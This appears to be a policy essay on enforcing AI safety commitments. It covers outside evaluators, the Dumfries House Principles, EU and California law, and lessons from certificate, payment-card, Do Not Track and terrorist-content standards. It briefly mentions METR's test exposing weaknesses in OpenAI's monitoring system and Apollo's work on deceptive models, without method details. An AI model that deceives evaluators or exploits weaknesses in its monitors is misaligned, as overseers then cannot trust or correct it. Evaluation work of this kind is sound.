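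CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from volunteering information, and assessors could then miss problems they didn't think to ask about.

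As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For a shared standard, this is the most serious gap. Apollo could do excellent work on deceptive models without learning that OpenAI had cut its hacking tests from ten days to four.

Outside evaluators have already published unwelcome findings. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. METR also lists two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, published in October and November, and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system that exposed several new weaknesses.

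Embedding improves detection and makes findings better informed, but METR still can't order Anthropic to withdraw a report or OpenAI to repair a monitor.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Several leading developers can support a text that contains no means of enforcement. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions on a set of principles and published ten of them on 4 December. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, according to The National.

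The Associated Press reports that the principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people to remain in control of it. They also state that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a hospital's AI assistant leaked patient records, the developer and the hospital could both endorse this sentence and still insist that the other should pay, because it doesn't specify who would decide what was foreseeable and how to divide the cost.

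Mynet's *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles bu sözlerle duyurdu!*, a Turkish report, describes the principles as voluntary and non-binding. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says that they are meant to express human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Such a text may help a legislature or a court later. By itself, it gives a developer under commercial pressure no reason to act differently, and the broad wording that made it easy to support would also make a breach hard to prove.

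Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester that November.

### Which laws could supply the penalty?

The European Union has the most complete legal backstop. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet its legal duties and show compliance another way.

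The EU's system has all four parts of enforcement. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It decides whether the developer broke the law, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or restrict the model's sale in Europe. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

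A company with revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If the Commission detected only a quarter of breaches, the expected fine would be at most $375 million, which would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that from a breach. A short lead over rivals could be worth that much, so the power to keep a model out of the European market may matter more than the fine.

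California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents. Because a developer writes its own framework, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

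The Act requires developers to say how they use outside assessors, but not to have an independent audit. Another California proposal, SB 813, would create a commission to license private verification organisations, and AI companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from liability. SB 813 was still a bill when Thomas described it in April 2026, and he criticised it because participation would be voluntary. A careful developer might join for the legal protection, but a careless one could stay out. This is the opposite of the problem with Responsible Care, but it is no better for the public.

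States can also sue under their existing powers, as California did against OpenAI in November. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which no consortium can do, but it usually comes after the harm.

The White House Accord creates no legal duty, and no federal agency has authority over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over reactors. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against businesses that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. Tom's Guide reports that the commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. The commission could have a case against a developer that advertised that it followed a shared safety standard but secretly skipped the tests. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had promised only to take safety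 seriously.

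## Which arrangements have lasted under commercial pressure?

AI laws and standards are too new to show which will last once following them becomes expensive. Four other arrangements have a longer record: the rules for website certificates, the security standard for payment cards, the Do Not Track signal in web browsers, and a shared database of terrorist content. In each case it matters who bore the cost, who could punish a company that ignored the rule, and what happened when the participants' interests diverged.

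### Web certificates: outvoted browsers get their way

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must verify that the site belongs to the bank. A *certificate authority* checks who controls a web address and signs a certificate, a small file that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Each browser maker keeps its own list of authorities it trusts. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a full-page warning.

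Certificate authorities and browser makers write joint rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either group can block it.

Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates argued for years over how long a certificate may last. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) explains that if a web address changes hands, the previous owner can impersonate the site until the old certificate expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce this danger but make more work. A company that replaces 500 certificates by hand, at an hour each, would spend about 220 hours a year if certificates lasted 825 days, 460 hours if they lasted 398, and 3,900 hours if they lasted 47.

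A proposal for a limit of about one year failed in 2017, and the Forum settled on 825 days (Helme, *Ballot SC22*). In 2019, Google proposed 398 days. All seven browser makers and similar companies voted in favour, but only 11 of the 31 voting authorities did, and the proposal needed 21 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

The authorities' customers would have done most of the extra work. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why Entrust, a large authority, voted no. He complained that the sponsors had provided no comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a poll by another authority, DigiCert, in which 81% of responding customers opposed the change and 70% did not automate certificate replacement. Customers who expected extra work may have been more likely to answer the poll, but an authority still had good reason not to annoy them.

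Apple then acted alone, announcing in March 2020 that its products would accept certificates issued from 1 September only if they lasted no more than 398 days (Wilson, 2020, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, but Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, judged that this was enough to impose the limit. A website normally shows every visitor the same certificate and can't easily keep a two-year one for Chrome users and a one-year one for iPhone owners, so the strictest large browser sets the limit for everyone.

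Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would have preferred the Forum to agree on the change. But Mozilla found that every authority in its programme already planned to meet Apple's deadline, and Mozilla intended to pursue the same limit through its own policy if the Forum rejected the change again.

In July the Forum wrote the browser makers' separate requirements into the joint standard. The certificate authorities approved this by 15 votes to 4 (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020)). Seven of the 15 had voted against the 398-day limit ten months earlier, but by then a no vote could not have exempted them from Apple's rule. The joint text was still useful because it gave auditors a standard to check against and saved authorities from combining several browsers' requirements themselves.

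In 2025 Apple proposed a much larger cut, to 47 days by March 2029. This time 25 certificate authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025)). At least six of the 25 had opposed 398 days in 2019. Some had probably changed their minds as automation spread, but the authorities also knew that a browser maker could impose the cut without them. SECOM, which abstained, said it supported shorter lifetimes in the long term, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The first reduction has already taken effect. SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026, according to its article *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

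### What browser makers do to an authority that breaks the rules

Browser makers can also force an authority out of the business. In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list drew attention to questionable certificates issued by Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had broken the Forum's rules many times and had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages until October 2018, which gave websites time to switch. Symantec's owners did not lose everything, because the company sold the business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a stake in DigiCert.

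Entrust was the next certificate issuer to lose browsers' trust. In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust, according to Nelson's *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (2025), an appeal by DigiCert to Entrust's customers. On 29 January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo.

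Neither removal required a vote in the Forum. Smaller breaches usually lead to a public report and a correction. In *GoDaddy*, a case opened by Sleevi, GoDaddy had to explain why it had issued certificates that exceeded the new 398-day limit. Breaches of this limit are easy to prove because every certificate includes its start and end dates.

### Payment cards: one standard, separate fines

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard once ran separate security programmes, so a shop that accepted several cards faced overlapping sets of rules. In December 2004 the networks combined them into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which includes rules on encrypting card numbers and restricting who can see them. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain it. Shops and banks can comment on drafts, but the networks control the council.

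The card networks shared the work of writing the standard but kept enforcement to themselves, so the council doesn't issue fines. If a shop breaks the standard, a network can fine the bank that handles the shop's card payments, and the bank normally passes the fine on under its contract with the shop. A shop that still refuses to comply may lose the ability to take cards.

Shops pay for most of the security work, while the banks that issue cards get much of the benefit of reduced fraud. Retailers resented this, but few could afford to stop taking cards in protest. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, an American trade association, asked the card networks to stop making shops keep card numbers for settling disputes, since thieves can't steal numbers that a shop doesn't have.

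Fines seem to have increased compliance. At the end of 2006, when only about a third of the largest American merchants had proved that they complied, Visa threatened their banks with fines of up to $25,000 a month for each merchant that had not. It also offered $20 million in rewards. A year later, about three-quarters had proved compliance. These are Visa's own figures, and it is impossible to tell from them how much of the increase was due to the fines and how much to the rewards.

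Passing an annual assessment was easier than staying compliant between assessments. Verizon, which sells such assessments, checked organisations between their annual assessments and found that 20% met every requirement in 2014, 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Verizon's customers may not be typical, and missing one requirement counts as failure. Still, the figures should have been much higher if organisations had treated the standard as a daily practice.

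A company could also pass an assessment without being secure. Heartland, a card payment processor, passed one in 2008, the same year thieves stole the details of more than 100 million cards from its systems. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and restored it after a new assessment. The standard remained in use after this and many other thefts, and the council has since made it stricter.

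### Do Not Track: a signal that advertisers could ignore

Do Not Track was a short message from a browser asking websites not to track the user's browsing. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group to define it. Sending the message was easy, and according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers could do so by 2018.

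The group's members disagreed about what a website should do when it received a Do Not Track signal. Advertisers wanted to stop showing that user targeted advertisements but keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy groups wanted most of the collection to stop. The group defined compliance in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, edited by Doty, West and colleagues (2019), and a website could choose whether to claim that it followed those practices.

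The default setting caused another dispute. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the message unless the user turned it off. Advertisers replied that the message would then express Microsoft's choice and not the user's. Yahoo said it would ignore the message from that browser. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a change to Apache, a widely used program for running websites, that made it discard the message from Internet Explorer 10.

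An invented example shows why the default mattered so much. A publisher earns $10 per thousand page views from users it can track and $5 from the rest. If 10% of visitors ask not to be tracked and the publisher complies, its average falls to $9.50. If browsers send that request by default and it comes from 60% of visitors, the average falls to $7. A publisher might accept a 5% loss to please its readers, but few would voluntarily accept a 30% loss.

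The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the W3C's Do Not Track working group in September 2013, and the group's co-chair Peter Swire left at about the same time. The W3C said it would continue "with renewed momentum" (Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*), but Swire was among those who doubted the effort. A few companies, including Twitter and Pinterest, promised to honour Do Not Track requests, each by its own rules (Cookie Law's *The End of Do Not Track*).

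The W3C group working on Do Not Track closed on 17 January 2019. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* records that too few companies had adopted the specification and that there was no sign more would. Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that by then the signal could even help trackers, because an unusual browser setting makes its user easier to recognise.

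After the group failed to agree, browser makers restricted tracking on their own. Firefox began blocking known trackers by default in 2019, and in 2020 Safari blocked all third-party cookies, the small files that let an advertiser recognise someone on different websites. These measures worked without the advertisers' consent. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase out such cookies too, but later abandoned the plan.

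California's privacy law requires businesses to respect a browser message called Global Privacy Control, which signals that a user objects to the sale of their personal data. The message is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but the state can penalise companies that ignore it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the message, among other things.

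### Terrorist content: sharing fingerprints

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. They did so under pressure from the American and European governments, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024). Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, which works as follows:

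1. A platform finds a terrorist video and computes its hash.
2. It adds the hash to the database, without sharing the video itself.
3. Other members compare the hashes of files on their own platforms with those in the database.
4. If one matches, the member decides under its own rules whether to remove the file.

Many of these hashes, unlike those in C2PA's signed records, change only slightly if someone edits the file, so a platform can recognise a cropped or compressed video.

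Taking part requires some engineering and moderation work, but a platform loses very little revenue because few advertisers want to appear beside terrorist videos. Each member also benefits from what the others find. Governments also apply pressure. Since 2022, platforms in the European Union have had to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and those that persistently fail can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

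GIFCT has grown under commercial pressure. It had 44 member companies in November 2026, when Meta chaired its board (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). GIFCT's director told the Combating Terrorism Center that technology companies run the board and that governments and civil-society groups have only an advisory role. The board has since added two elected seats, which went to Discord and Twitch for 2026 (GIFCT, 2025).

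The members' interests diverged after Elon Musk bought Twitter, one of GIFCT's founders, and renamed it X. Israel Hayom reported in August 2024 that X had reduced its moderation, and that people within GIFCT thought X's board seat undermined the group's credibility. But GIFCT had no good way to punish X. Cutting it off from the database would have made terrorist videos harder to detect on X. A platform that lost its board seat, whether by resignation or expulsion, would lose little except prestige.

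### The four cases side by side

| | Web certificates | Payment cards | Do Not Track | Terrorist content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule | Authorities and browser makers, voting separately | The card networks | A mixed group at the W3C | Platforms |
| Who bore the cost | Websites and authorities | Shops and payment processors | Advertisers and publishers | Platforms, though the cost was small |
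| Who could punish | Each browser maker | Each card network, through the shop's bank | Nobody | Governments, under their own laws |
| When interests split | Apple imposed the limit that authorities had rejected | The networks kept the rule and fined those that broke it | Advertisers left and ignored the signal | Some within GIFCT objected to X's seat on its board |
| Did the rule last? | Yes, and it became stricter | Yes, though many firms lapsed between assessments | No | Yes, but it has rarely been costly to follow |

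### Does control of something members need explain the difference?

One hypothesis is that a jointly written rule lasts when a few parties control something the other members need. Web certificates and payment cards fit this well, because certificate authorities need browsers to trust them and shops need to accept cards. The hypothesis also fits the nuclear operators, who had a regulator behind them, and the chemical companies, who did not. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, no one had the kind of power over it that browser makers and card networks have in those cases.

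Do Not Track shows that enforcement has to be part of the standard. Browser makers could have blocked third-party cookies from any advertiser that ignored a user's request not to be tracked, but they did not build this into the standard. The largest of them would have hurt its own business by doing so. A company with the power to enforce a rule is unlikely to use it if it would bear much of the cost.

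Control is also of little use if violations go undetected. An earlier W3C privacy standard, P3P, let a website describe its use of data in a code that browsers could read. By default, Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites that did not send an acceptable code, so websites had a strong reason to send one. But the browser did not check whether the code was accurate. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of the 33,139 codes they collected, and concluded that some sites had written theirs to get past the blocking.

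GIFCT has lasted without anyone holding such control, which suggests that a rule that is cheap to follow does not need it. People can also escape control if they can replace what the other party controls. Users of open-source software have done this by forking it, but websites can't replace the users they reach through Chrome.

The word "jointly" also needs some qualification, because in 2020 the browser makers decided the limit on certificate lifetimes and the Forum's vote mostly recorded their decision. They could make the certificate authorities follow it, but nobody had similar power over the browser makers. Apple could have relaxed the limit on its own devices, and then only the other browsers' stricter limits would have kept certificate lifetimes short.

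Four cases cannot establish the hypothesis. GIFCT hardly tests it, because its rule cost little to follow. The rule lasted in two of the other three cases, and an irrelevant feature that two of the three happened to share would match that result one time in three. Certificates and cards also share other features, such as a detailed technical text and regular audits, and either of these might be the real reason their rules lasted.

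The choice of cases may also favour the hypothesis. All four left good public records, whereas a standard abandoned after two meetings usually leaves none. A fairer test would list every industry standard proposed in some period, record who controlled what before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many rules survived. Until somebody does this, the hypothesis is best treated as a plausible account of how some rules last.

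### How the power to exclude can be abused

A company that can exclude others for breaking a safety rule can also exclude them for its own benefit. Google decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts, and it also runs its own. Entrust, another authority, voted against the browser makers in 2019 and 2020 and lost Chrome's trust in 2024. There is no sign that Google was retaliating. It gave detailed reasons, and other authorities that voted no remained in business. But Entrust could not appeal to anyone with power over Google.

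Privacy provides a clearer example of mixed motives. Since 2021, Apple has made other companies' iPhone apps ask permission before tracking users. Most people probably welcome the question. But in March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the scheme, finding that it burdened other companies more than necessary and treated them less favourably than Apple. Britain's competition authority supervised Google's plan to remove cookies from Chrome because it feared the change would favour Google's own advertising business.

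The card networks' fines have led to disputes too. In 2013 the retailer Genesco sued Visa to recover about $13 million that Visa had collected after thieves broke into Genesco's network. Genesco argued that it had not broken the standard and that the charges were unlawful penalties. The companies settled. A small shop, with less money for a lawsuit, would probably have accepted the charges.

Publishing the evidence makes this kind of abuse harder. Authorities have to publicly disclose their mistakes, so a website owner can read the incident reports and judge whether Google's decision was reasonable. Having several enforcers also helps. If Chrome had distrusted Entrust unfairly, Mozilla and Apple could have kept trusting it, although losing Chrome alone would probably have ended its certificate business.

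### Who could play this part in AI?

Cloud hosts control the computing power that most AI developers need, because training a frontier model takes more than a small company can buy for itself. But the largest hosts compete with those developers or own parts of them. Hosts also depend on developers for revenue. A host that cut off a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars a year, whereas a card network loses very little when it expels a shop. Hosts that agreed to cut off a developer together would face antitrust risks. And some developers now build their own data centres, which would make them less dependent on hosts.

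Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that skips safeguards, or charge it more. But a developer that disliked the insurer's conditions could go uninsured, unless a law required insurance or a large bank required it before buying an AI system.

Large buyers have more immediate leverage, but it depends on their share of a developer's sales. If a government buys $1 billion of AI a year from a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it can threaten to withhold 2% of that revenue. If skipping safeguards would raise the developer's sales by 5%, it would still gain more revenue than it lost, even before counting the money saved on safeguards.

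Buyers are better placed to enforce tests of a model than rules about its use. Apple could enforce a limit with less than a fifth of the market because websites use one certificate for everybody. Similarly, if a hospital group insists on a hacking test before release, the developer has to test the model that all its customers will use. But if the group insists on close monitoring of users, the developer can monitor only the hospitals' accounts.

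Governments can exclude a company from a whole market without losing sales. Of the candidates, only they could also act against the cloud hosts. But their power is as open to abuse as a browser maker's. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its letter gave no specific details of the reason. By contrast, Google gave Entrust more than four months' notice and published its reasons.
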